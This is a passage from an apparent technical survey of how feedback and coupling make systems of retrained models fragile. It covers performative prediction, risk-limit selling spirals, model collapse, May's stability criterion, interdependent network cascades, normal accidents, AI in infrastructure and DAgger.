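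The other two symbols, γ and β, describe the loss. Its slope gets steeper by at least γ for each unit the parameters move away from their best values, so a large γ means the data firmly determine the best parameters. The constant β is the most the slope can change per unit change in either the data or the parameters.

A unit change in the model therefore shifts the data by at most ε. This shifts the slope of the loss by at most βε, which moves the best parameters by at most βε/γ. The loop gain of retraining is thus at most βε/γ, and the condition requires this bound to be below 1.

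For a model that predicts an average by minimising ½(z − θ)², the slope is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1. Suppose a shop would sell 100 units a week without a forecast, and each unit forecast adds 0.6 to sales, so ε is 0.6. A first forecast of 100 leads to sales of 160. After retraining, the module forecasts 160 and the shop sells 196. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 250, the level at which sales equal the forecast.

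If ε is too large, retraining may keep changing the model forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A traffic service would behave like this if drivers always avoided a road when the service predicted congestion there, and always filled it when the service predicted none.

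Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss lacks either of the other two properties, even when ε is very small. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the theorem in this form, guaranteeing convergence only if all three assumptions hold. Some systems that violate the condition will converge anyway, because ε and β are worst-case limits.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts the probability that a coin lands heads, and its prediction influences the coin. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 in their formulas, retraining settles on a model that predicts 77% for one type of coin, which then lands heads 77% of the time. The model with the lowest average loss predicts 90% for that coin, which then lands heads 80% of the time. This prediction is further from the true probability, but the average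 loss is lower because the prediction makes the coin more predictable.

The stable model is within a bounded distance of the best one, and the bound shrinks as ε does. But a stable model can pass every accuracy test and still have a large effect on the outcome. The shop's module is exactly right when it forecasts 250, although demand would have been 100 without the forecast.

### Two modules that move the same average

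Suppose the shop has two modules, one that sets shelf space and one that sets advertising. Both forecast the same sales from the same record, and each adds 0.6 units to sales for every unit it forecasts. If both start at the same forecast and the shop retrains them together, the combined factor is 1.2.

| Retrainings | Forecast, one module | Sales, one module | Forecast by each of two modules | Sales, two modules |
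|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 220 |
| 1 | 160 | 196 | 220 | 364 |
| 2 | 196 | 218 | 364 | 537 |
| 10 | 249 | 249 | 3,215 | 3,958 |

In a real shop, the growth would stop when stock or customers ran out. Until then, each version of each module fits the latest sales perfectly, so a test on held-out records from the same week would show no error. The error appears only after deployment, when the new forecasts change sales again.

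Retraining the modules in turn doesn't help. Each module still settles when the other's forecast stays fixed, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that both are stable. But the shelf-space module's settled forecast changes by 1.5 units (0.6/0.4) for each unit of change in the advertising forecast, and the advertising module responds to shelf space in the same way. A disturbance therefore grows by half each time a module is retrained.

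With more modules, it matters which module affects which, so adding up the influences is not enough. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put the influences in a matrix Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how far a unit change in module j can move the best parameters of module i. Retraining is certain to converge if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Every entry in the shop's 2×2 matrix is 0.6, so its spectral radius is 1.2.

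As in a one-way chain, influence in only one direction can't destabilise retraining, however strong it is. Suppose each module still has an influence of 0.6 on itself, and the first has an influence of 5 on the second, which has none on the first. The spectral radius is then 0.6. A disturbance of 1 in the first module can reach 6 in the second after two retrainings before dying away.

An earlier condition for convergence, by Narang and others, combines all the influences into a single number, which in a simple class of problems is the square root of the sum of their squares. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare the two conditions on a ring of modules in which each influences only the next. With ten modules and an influence of 0.5, the earlier measure is about 1.58, which is too large to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is only 0.5, so a disturbance halves at every retraining.

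Each retraining on limited data adds new errors. If the system only narrowly satisfies the condition, these errors can build up to a large total, as in a fast loop with a gain just below 1.

Retraining can converge even when the spectral radius is above 1, because the condition, like the small-gain theorem, uses the sizes of effects and ignores their signs. If one of the shop's modules lowered sales by 0.6 per unit forecast, the matrix would be the same, but the two effects would cancel and both forecasts would settle at 100 after two retrainings. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that, in some systems above the threshold, every learner limited to local information accumulates losses in proportion to time. Their result covers a limited number of rounds, which gets smaller as the spectral radius rises further above 1.

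### Overshooting and chaos

In the shop, high forecasts raise sales. A high prediction can also lower the outcome, as when a congestion warning keeps drivers off a road. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several regression modules with this kind of influence.

The modules in their study all predict the same outcome from the same inputs x, and the outcome is

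y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ)·x + noise.

Here θ⁰ contains the weights that would apply without any predictions, θⁱ contains module i's weights, and λᵢ is that module's influence. An investment fund's influence might be the amount of money it trades with. In each round, every module adjusts its weights in the direction that would have reduced its squared error on the latest data, by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

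Piliouras and Yu prove that the modules converge to the stable weights if the influences are fixed, the learning rates are small enough and do not differ too widely, no input is redundant, and some more technical conditions hold. In this system, the stable weights are also the ones with the lowest total loss.

The opposite result applies when there are two inputs that aren't too strongly related and the modules have the same learning rate. However small that rate is, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is large enough. Piliouras and Yu use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay together.

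One of their simulations shows how the number of modules matters. The stable weight on the first input is 0.7, and their formula implies that small disturbances die away only if

learning rate × (1 + L) < 0.476.

With a learning rate of 0.05, L must therefore be below about 8.5. If each module has an influence of 1, eight modules settle, but adding a ninth makes all of them oscillate. At L = 14, the simulation is chaotic. A weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The modules behaved similarly when they had only noisy estimates of the slope.

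The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because in the proof all the modules start with identical weights, and Li and Yorke's definition of chaos does not require most starting points to lead to erratic paths. It also covers only one learning rule in a very simple market. The oscillation at nine modules is probably the more useful warning for engineers, since the system becomes unpredictable in practice whether or not it is formally chaotic.

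Cautious updating works here because the modules overshoot. Suppose that raising a single forecast by 1 lowers the outcome by 1.2. Each full retraining then multiplies a disturbance by −1.2, so the forecast swings further each time. If the engineers move the forecast only halfway to its new value, the factor is −0.1 and the swings quickly disappear. Moving halfway does not stabilise the shop's two modules, because their errors keep the same sign from one retraining to the next. The factor falls only from 1.2 to 1.1, so the errors still grow.

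The same distinction applies to retraining on older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when models use records from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Convergence was also faster in the paper's experiments. In the example with a factor of −1.2, averaging the last two rounds makes disturbances shrink by about 23% a round. For the shop, it only slows their growth from 20% to 13% a round.

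### Risk limits fitted to recent prices

Financial firms retrain some of their models every day. A common one estimates value at risk, the loss that a firm's investments should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. The estimate depends on volatility, the typical size of daily price changes, which the firm calculates from recent prices. If price changes follow a normal distribution, a limit on value at risk allows

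largest position = limit / (2.33 × estimated daily volatility).

Suppose this permits a position of $100 million when the estimated volatility is 1%. If the estimate rises to 1.5%, the permitted position falls to $67 million. The firm has to sell even if its view of the investment hasn't changed.

Suppose the firm updates the square of its volatility estimate by giving 6% of the weight to the latest squared price change and 94% to its previous value. A one-day fall of 4.7% then raises the estimate from 1% to 1.5%. If prices move by only 1% the next day, the estimate starts to fall. But if many firms have the same limit and their sales push prices down another 4%, the estimate rises to 1.75% and the permitted position falls to $57 million.

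In *Endogenous Risk* (2002), Danielsson and Shin use "endogenous risk" to mean risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies internally. They criticise risk models for treating the market like roulette, where the results don't depend on anyone's bets. A market is closer to poker, where each player's result depends on what the others do. The mistake is harmless in normal conditions, but the models are meant for crises, when many firms act at once.

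Danielsson and Shin's main comparison is with the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000 and then closed for over 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and if a thousand people stepped independently, these pushes would mostly cancel. According to Danielsson and Shin, the walkers stopped being independent once the bridge moved, because they all adjusted their balance to the same movement and pushed it further. In later tests, the sway increased only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge but rose sharply when ten more joined them.

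The stock market crash of October 1987 involved a similar loop, though its rules came from a formula rather than from refitted models. Portfolio insurance limited investors' losses by selling shares as prices fell. Investors had about $100 billion in formal portfolio insurance programmes, roughly 3% of the market's value. Danielsson and Shin think the selling pressure was greater, because many other investors followed informal rules with the same effect.

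The market fell by about 10% from 14 to 16 October. The formulas called for sales of around $12 billion, but investors had sold only about $4 billion, so a large backlog remained when trading opened on Monday the 19th. Each investor's calculation relied on selling at close to the current price, which became impossible when so many tried to sell at once.

More accurate risk estimates would not necessarily remove this loop. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which every firm knows the true volatility and keeps its value at risk below its capital. When prices fall, firms lose capital and must sell. Their sales lower prices further and raise volatility, which forces more sales.

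The firms in this model are indifferent to risk, so the extra volatility comes entirely from their limits. Outside events alone would cause volatility of 40% a year. When firms have plenty of capital, volatility is below that level, because they absorb shocks by buying what others sell. As their capital runs down, volatility rises well above 40%, and the prices of otherwise unrelated investments begin to move together. The numbers are illustrative, since Danielsson and colleagues had not fitted the model to real markets.

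Calm periods can therefore make a crisis more likely. If firms' own trading reduces volatility from 1% to 0.5% a day, the firms can double their positions without exceeding their risk limit. The record then contains little evidence of danger because their trading has been suppressing the volatility that would reveal it.

Danielsson, Zigrand and Shin simulated markets with and without risk limits of this kind. With the limits, prices were lower, trading was harder and volatility was higher, especially in crises. A limit can still protect the firm that applies it, as long as few others are selling.

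### August 2007

From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States reported record losses. The losses were concentrated among funds that used quantitative models to buy shares they expected to do well and bet against others. The market as a whole had been largely calm. An earlier paper by Khandani and Lo quotes the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible, so the models must have been badly wrong about the risk.

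Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. In their account, these sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. Because funds do not publish their positions, they simulated portfolios based on five well-known ways of ranking shares, such as recent price gains or the ratio of a company's book value to its share price.

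They found several signs of forced selling. Portfolios based on value measures such as book value had been losing money since July. The five rankings had never explained more than 5% of the differences in trading activity between shares that year before July, but in early August they explained more than 10%. Shares near the top or bottom of a ranking changed hands unusually often, as one would expect if funds using those rankings were closing their positions.

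The recovery is stronger evidence of forced selling. Prices reversed sharply on Friday 10 August, and by the close on the following Monday all five simulated portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of the 8th. Prices can return to normal once forced selling stops, whereas bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect.

Many funds would have missed much of the recovery because they had borrowed to increase their positions. A fund with positions based on recent price gains and worth eight times its capital would have lost about 31% in two days. If it cut its positions to limit further losses, it could not regain everything when prices returned to their old level.

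Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple strategy that buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen. This strategy normally makes a small profit and steadies prices. It began to lose money on 6 and 7 August, and lost far more on the 8th. Khandani and Lo suggest that funds using such strategies withdrew from the market after the first losses, which removed a source of stability just as selling increased. The daily version of the strategy would have earned 8.2% if set up on the 8th and held for five days, but few investors could afford to hold it that long.

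Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". They could not see who sold, why they sold or what their risk limits were. The simulations support a loop between falling prices and forced sales, but they can't distinguish sales caused by higher volatility estimates from sales made for other reasons, such as lenders demanding repayment or rules that close a position after a fixed loss. The funds' similar models probably mattered, since funds with different holdings would not have suffered from the same sales.

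The risk models were fitted to data from years when these funds were a smaller part of the market. Khandani and Lo quote the analyst Rothman, who concluded that the models understated risk because they were not calibrated for quantitative managers becoming an asset class of their own. Each team could have fitted its model correctly to that data and still been unprepared, as with modules that fail together because they share training data. In this case, the funds' own growth had also made the data out of date.

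### Outputs that enter the record as data

A module can distort the training record without affecting the outside world if later versions treat its outputs as real observations. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2024 with work on generative models, which produce text or images. They trained each new model on the output of the one before. In what they called "model collapse", rare cases disappeared first, and the models eventually produced a narrow, distorted version of the original data.

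A simpler model shows why. Suppose an engineer estimates the average and spread of 100 measurements, generates 100 artificial measurements with that average and spread, discards the originals and repeats the process. With 100 points, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too small on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original. The new data can't correct the error because they are generated from the previous estimate.

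Errors in the estimated average also accumulate. If the spread stays fixed, each round adds an independent random error of the same typical size, so the variance of the total error after 100 rounds is 100 times the variance after one.

Other researchers replied that this happens only because each generation discards the original data, and that keeping it prevented collapse in the settings they tested. In the same example, if the engineer adds each new batch to the existing data instead of replacing it, the new errors have less and less influence. After 100 rounds, the engineer has a hundred times as much data as at the start, and the variance of the error in the average is 1.63 times its original value. It can never exceed 1.65 times that value.

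The disagreement is therefore largely about how data collection works in practice. Keeping the original record prevents runaway errors in this example, but it adds no information about conditions that have changed since. New observations could provide that information if engineers can tell them apart from the outputs of other models, which is harder when many modules write to a common record without labelling their entries. Old data also help less when a module changes the world itself, as the shop's two forecasting modules do, because the latest sales are real and will keep growing.

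## General theories of fragility in coupled systems

Ecologists, physicists, economists and sociologists have proposed theories of why systems with many connected parts fail. In some of these theories, coupling itself is the danger. In others, connections can also absorb disturbances, and the outcome depends on the size of the disturbance and on what the connections carry.

### May's criterion

Ecologists used to believe that ecosystems with many species and connections were the most stable. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), they reasoned that a large network could absorb a disturbance more easily because its other parts had more ways to adjust. In 1972, Robert May showed mathematically that the opposite holds if the connections are random.

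Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, describe his model. It has S species near an equilibrium, and each species alone would return to its normal level at a rate of 1. Any given species affects any other with probability C, known as the connectance. The strengths of these effects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so half are positive and half negative. When S is large, the system is almost certainly unstable if

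σ√(SC) > 1.

Allesina and Tang note that such criteria hold for any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, so the "species" can be modules. Each module receives effects from about SC others. These effects partly cancel because their signs are random, and their combined size is typically about σ√(SC). This works against the module's own tendency to return to normal at a rate of 1. More precisely, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) links the result to a theorem about the eigenvalues of random matrices. The eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, and disturbances grow once the disc extends past zero.

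With C = 0.1, the threshold for σ is 0.32 in a system of 100 modules and 0.16 in a system of 400. In both cases, every module is stable on its own, as in the earlier example of two modules.

A system can also cross the threshold without gaining any modules. With 100 modules, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the value of σ√(SC) is 0.63. If unfamiliar conditions double every module's sensitivity, the value rises to 1.26.

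### How structure moves the threshold

Engineers don't connect modules at random, so May's model is a baseline for what to expect without any design. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* describes his paper as "something of a polemic". Allesina and Tang calculated how the threshold changes when the effects between two species follow a pattern. The table gives the largest systems that were stable at least half the time in their simulations, with C = 0.33, σ = 0.1 and a return rate of 0.25.

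| Effects within each connected pair | Largest system |
|---|---|
| Each raises the other | 8 |
| Each raises the other or each lowers the other, at random | 11 |
| Random signs | 26 |
| One raises the other, which lowers it in return | 148 |
| The same, arranged like a realistic food web | 75 |

The pairs with opposite signs, which ecologists would call predators and prey, are negative feedback loops, like a heater and a thermostat. They raise the threshold for σ√(SC) from 1 to about 2.75. Pairs with matching signs, both positive or both negative at random, reinforce each other and lower the threshold to about 0.61. But the model leaves out delays, which can turn an opposing effect into a reinforcing one.

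Systems in which every effect is positive lose stability much faster as they grow. No effects cancel, so the combined effect on each module increases in proportion to S instead of √S. With σ = 0.05, C = 0.1 and a return rate of 1, the formulas give a limit of about 4,000 modules if the signs are random but only about 250 if all the effects are positive. Modules that respond to the same trend in the same way, like the shop's two forecasting modules, are closer to the all-positive case.

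Realistic structure can make a system less stable. Arranging the predator-prey pairs like a food web roughly halved the largest size at which the system remained stable. Allesina and Tang caution that their comparison kept the average strength of the effects the same, whereas in nature a species that interacts with many others usually does so weakly.

*Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2020) objects more fundamentally to drawing interaction strengths at random. It derives them from the rules governing how the parts interact, which produces patterns that a random matrix lacks. It concludes that large complex systems "not only can, but, often must be stable", although some of the rules it examines make them unstable. Predicting stability therefore requires knowing the signs and strengths of the modules' effects on each other, as well as the number of modules and connections.

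### Two networks that need each other

May's criterion concerns small disturbances that grow. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied parts that stop working altogether. Their example is a power grid and its communication network. Each power station needs a particular computer to control it, and that computer needs electricity from the station.

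In their model, a node works only if its partner in the other network works and it still belongs to its own network's main cluster, the largest group of connected nodes. A failure then spreads as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them lose power.
2. The remaining power grid breaks into pieces. Stations outside the main cluster fail, and so do their computers.
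3. The communication network has different connections, so these losses cut off other computers. The stations that depend on those computers fail too.
4. The new gaps in the power grid cut off more stations, and the process repeats until one round causes no further failures.

Suppose both networks are very large and random, with an average of k connections per node. If a share p of the nodes survives the initial failure, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

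P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. The table gives the results for k = 4.

| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when fewer than 25% of its nodes are left (1/k). The interdependent pair collapses completely when about 61% of nodes are left (2.4554/k), although almost a third of all nodes would otherwise still be working at that point.

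The collapse is abrupt because a node works only if it is connected to the working cluster in both networks. If the cluster contains only 1% of nodes, a node with about four connections in each network has a 4% chance of a link to it in one network but only about a 0.15% chance in both. Such a small cluster can't sustain itself, so the working cluster can't shrink smoothly to nothing. After losing 38% of its nodes, the system would still be working, though less well, just before it failed completely.

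*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates a cascade by simulating one on a map of Italy's power grid, which suffered a nationwide blackout in 2003. One failed power station shuts down four computers, which cuts off three more, and the cascade eventually disables over half the system. The simulation assumes that each computer relies on the nearest power station, so it is not a reconstruction of the blackout.

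Weaker dependence between networks makes the collapse gradual. Havlin and colleagues report simulations in which the collapse was abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on the other network but smooth when only 10% did. An emergency power supply removes this kind of dependency.

How abruptly coupled networks collapse also depends on how their links are arranged. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) found that coupling two networks does not generally make their collapse more abrupt. It suggests that real networks may behave more like regular grids, in which nodes connect mainly to their neighbours, than like random networks. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) shows that the collapse is gradual if most links are common to both networks, because a break in one then tends to coincide with a break in the other. Real systems appear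 to have such a shared core of links.

### Links that absorb a disturbance

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a dependency can only do harm. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a model in which a link can also carry load away. Each node can hold a limited load. When a node exceeds its limit, it passes one unit of load to each neighbour, which may then exceed its own limit. Most cascades stay small, but a few spread through nearly the whole network.

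In one study, researchers connected two random networks and varied the probability that a node had a link to the other network. Raising this probability from 0.0005 to 0.075 reduced the chance of a cascade spreading across more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network took some of the load. Adding more links beyond that point made such cascades more likely again. The extra links gave the neighbouring network more ways to pass on its own load. They also increased the total load the system could hold, which could feed larger cascades.

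The number of links that is best for one network can be bad for the whole system. Adding links between two networks to limit large cascades within each one made the largest cascades across both bigger. If the networks differed in capacity or load, their optimal numbers of links also differed, so the number they shared could be best for only one of them.

The load in this model moves only between neighbours. In a real power grid, electricity redistributes across the network when a line fails, so the next overload can be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, therefore simulated these flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They coupled it to a communication network that reported overloads to a control centre, which could reduce supply or demand before more lines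 failed.

They tested three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks, each time starting with the random failure of 5% of nodes. In the first, the communication network had reliable batteries and kept working during power failures. In the second, a communication node was more likely to fail the more electricity its area lost. More coupling made the grid more robust in both cases, because the benefits of control outweighed the added dependence. In the third, power equipment shut down immediately if its communication node failed, and more coupling made the grid less robust.

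Korkali and colleagues call that last version extreme because power companies design their systems to avoid it. Software does not always have this protection. Cloudflare's newer proxy stopped serving pages when it received a bad file for one of its modules, although it could presumably have served them without a bot score. The effect of a link therefore depends heavily on what designers choose to have a module do when the link fails.

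### Small shocks and large ones

The effect of connections can also depend on the size of the shock. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to each other and finds that dense connections make the system more stable as long as shocks are small enough. When shocks exceed a certain size, the same connections spread the losses and make the system more fragile.

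In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10. A bank with a larger loss fails and splits the excess equally among the banks that lent to it. Any loss those lenders can't absorb falls on creditors outside the network. In the dense network, every bank has borrowed from all nine others. In the divided network, the banks form two groups of five and borrow only within their group.

| Initial loss at one bank | Banks that fail, dense network | Banks that fail, divided network |
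|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 |

After a loss of 80, the excess of 70 costs each lender 7.8 in the dense network, which it can absorb, but 17.5 in the divided one, which it cannot. After a loss of 200, each lender's share exceeds the 10 it can absorb in both networks, and only banks with no connection to the first survive. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013), which summarises an earlier version of the work, describes the banks' spare cash and their senior creditors as shock absorbers. When a bank has only weak links to others, its senior creditors bear most of a large loss, which protects the rest of the system.

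This result matters for rare conditions because operating records consist mostly of small shocks. If 999 shocks in a thousand are losses of 80 and one is a loss of 200, the dense network averages about one failed bank per shock and the divided network averages five. A designer who wants the fewest failures on average should choose the dense network, even knowing about the large shock. The divided network is better only if losing all ten banks at once is far worse than losing five many times over, as total failure may be for a power grid or a payment system. Records that contain no large shock don't show this trade-off.

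Dense links can protect banks because each bank loses less when more banks share a loss. Modules that share data get a similar benefit only if they combine several sources, since ten modules that copy a wrong number all receive the whole error. Suppose ten modules each have a sensor and can tolerate an error of 5. If one sensor is wrong by 40 and every module uses the average of all ten, each has an error of 4 and none fails. If the sensor is wrong by 1,000, the average is wrong by 100 and all ten fail, whereas only one would have failed if each had used its own sensor. Modules can avoid this by discarding extreme readings, provided most of the sensors are right.

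### Protection against expected disturbances

Designers can make a system more fragile in some conditions by protecting it well in others. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use the title term for systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite particular hazards. They argue that such systems are robust to the uncertainties their design allows for but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

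One of their examples is a forest in which lightning is more likely in some places than others and firebreaks cost money. Suppose the forest has a northern and a southern half of 100 hectares each, and 90% of fires start in the north. The owner can afford to divide the forest into 20 blocks, and a fire burns one block. The best plan is 15 blocks in the north and 5 in the south, which gives an average loss of 8 hectares per fire, compared with 10 hectares with 10 blocks in each half. If the weather changes and 90% of fires start in the south, the optimised forest loses an average of 18.7 hectares per fire, while the equally divided one still loses 10.

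Fitting a model to minimise its average error leaves it similarly exposed to rare inputs. Ariane 5's duplicate inertial units are another example, since they protected only against random hardware faults. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of an organism that can cope with large changes in its environment but can die if a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that lets it cope.

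Carlson and Doyle also used their theory to explain why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, a pattern in which most events are small and a few are enormous. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they derived this power law by assuming other power laws, including one for how the probability of a fire varies from place to place. Finding a power law in blackout sizes would therefore be weak evidence that optimisation had caused it. But neither the forest example nor the basic argument about fragility depends on a power law.

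The fragility can be avoided. An owner who is unsure where fires will start could divide the forest equally and accept an extra loss of 2 hectares per fire. The theory gives a reason to compare designs under several assumptions about future conditions, but it can't predict which unexpected disturbance will occur.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called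 these "normal accidents" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

Neither complexity nor tight coupling is enough alone. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely stops the others. Engineers can understand how a dam might fail, even though it is tightly coupled. A nuclear power station has both properties, and Perrow thought they place conflicting demands on its operators, who need freedom to investigate unexpected interactions but also need to follow fixed procedures immediately. Safety devices can make the problem worse by adding more parts that interact.

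Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this view by studying organisations that avoided serious accidents in dangerous work, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the good records to constant training, backup staff, careful reporting of small errors, and letting the people with the most relevant expertise take charge in an emergency. Perrow's supporters replied that the researchers had chosen successful organisations, and that a long record without a disaster does not show that one can't happen. In the 1990s, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety history of American nuclear weapons and found many near misses, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better.

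The two positions conflict less than the debate suggests. Perrow argued that the chance of an accident can't be zero, while the Berkeley group studied how organisations keep it low. Both positions are hard to test, because nobody has an agreed measure of interactive complexity or a count of the accidents that good practice prevented. The practices the Berkeley group observed also depend on people having time to notice a problem. Operators had that time before the 2003 blackout, but nobody could have stepped in between the failures of Ariane 5's two inertial units.

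### Nearly separate modules

In the 1960s, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon offered an explanation for why many complex systems survive for a long time. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When a customer interrupts the first watchmaker, his unfinished watch falls apart. The second builds stable units of ten parts and joins these into larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted.

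If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch and the second about 1,200. Complex systems made of stable modules are therefore far more likely to be completed, whether by design or by evolution. This helps explain why modular systems are common, but a system that is easy to build may still be unstable once it runs.

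Simon's idea of near-decomposability concerns how such systems behave in use. In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within a module and weakly between modules. In a building, for example, air within a room mixes in minutes, but heat takes hours to pass through a thick wall. An engineer can therefore treat each room separately over a few minutes, but over a day has to account for the other rooms, usually only through their average temperature.

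Weak links give operators time to contain a fault before it reaches other modules. They also make problems slower to appear, so a short test can miss a slow instability between modules, as the one-year climate runs did.

A link is weak enough only if it is small compared with the system's margin of stability. In the earlier two-module example with an internal coupling of 0.8, the slowest disturbance decays at a rate of 0.2. Suppose an engineer connects two such pairs, so that each module also receives ε times the output of its counterpart in the other pair. Disturbances common to all four modules then change at a rate of −0.2 + ε, so the system becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.2, a quarter of the internal coupling. If each pair is linked to ten others, links of strength 0.03 destabilise the system, because the rate becomes −0.2 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.1.

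May's work gives some support to modular designs. He noted that random systems of 12 species with a connectance of 15% were almost never stable, but 35% were stable when the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four. σ√(SC) is the same in both cases, so the advantage comes from the groups being too small for the sharp threshold to apply. Separating large random modules without reducing their total number of links would not raise the threshold, but it would stop an unstable module from disturbing the others.

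This protection depends on finding all the links, including shared training records, which a diagram of the system's connections may not show.

### AI in critical infrastructure

These theories suggest how AI could spread failures between infrastructure systems, but there is little direct evidence of how often it does. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the security risks of frontier AI (large general-purpose systems, including language models and agents) in services such as energy, water, transport and finance. They kept 226 of the 250 records they screened and sorted them by the risks they covered, counting some more than once.

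| Subject | Sources |
|---|---|
| New capabilities for attack and defence | 157 |
| Ways to compromise data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Loss of effective human control | 40 |
| Organisations' ability to respond | 35 |
| Spread of failures between systems | 23 |

Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on spread between systems is "comparatively sparse" because such cascades are hard to observe and their causes are hard to confirm. They warn that their counts measure how much has been published, not how often incidents occur. They also probably left out some relevant work, because they included accidental failures only if these were connected to security. Such a survey would miss much of the research on ordinary regression models that fail in unusual weather.

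Thapa and colleagues describe mechanisms similar to those in older systems. A corrupted demand forecast could lead a grid operator to schedule the wrong amount of power, which could cause protective equipment to disconnect lines. Several operators could depend on the same faulty model. Automatic protection systems could react to each other and amplify a disturbance. Their main example, in which an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after someone tampers with its documents, is hypothetical.

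Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply Perrow's theory to robots and other AI systems that act directly on infrastructure. They argue that AI handles the kinds of variation represented in its training data but struggles with cascading failures and other events outside that data. They also expect tight coupling to let small faults escalate. Both claims fit what researchers have measured in simpler systems, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue from existing literature and report no new measurements of AI failures in working infrastructure.

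## Ways to limit the damage, and how well they work

Engineers can keep a module closer to familiar conditions, limit the effects of its errors, watch for unfamiliar inputs, or hand control to a simpler system. Some evidence supports most of these measures, but each can fail in the rare conditions it is meant for, and some create new couplings.

### Training a module on the situations it creates

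A module that imitates an expert eventually makes a mistake that takes it outside the expert's recordings. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced alongside their bounds on imitation errors, adds such situations to the training data. For a steering module, the steps are:

1. Engineers record an expert driver and fit a first version of the module to the recordings.
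2. The module drives, with the expert taking over some of the time in early rounds, and the engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the correct steering angle for each of these situations.
4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new version to the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that performs best when it drives by itself.

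In the earlier control example, the fitted module learned not to respond to z because z was always zero in the record. Under DAgger, that module would run, z would drift to, say, 0.01, and the expert would give 0.01 as the correct output. Training on this one example would set the weight on z to 1, so the next version would stabilise the system.

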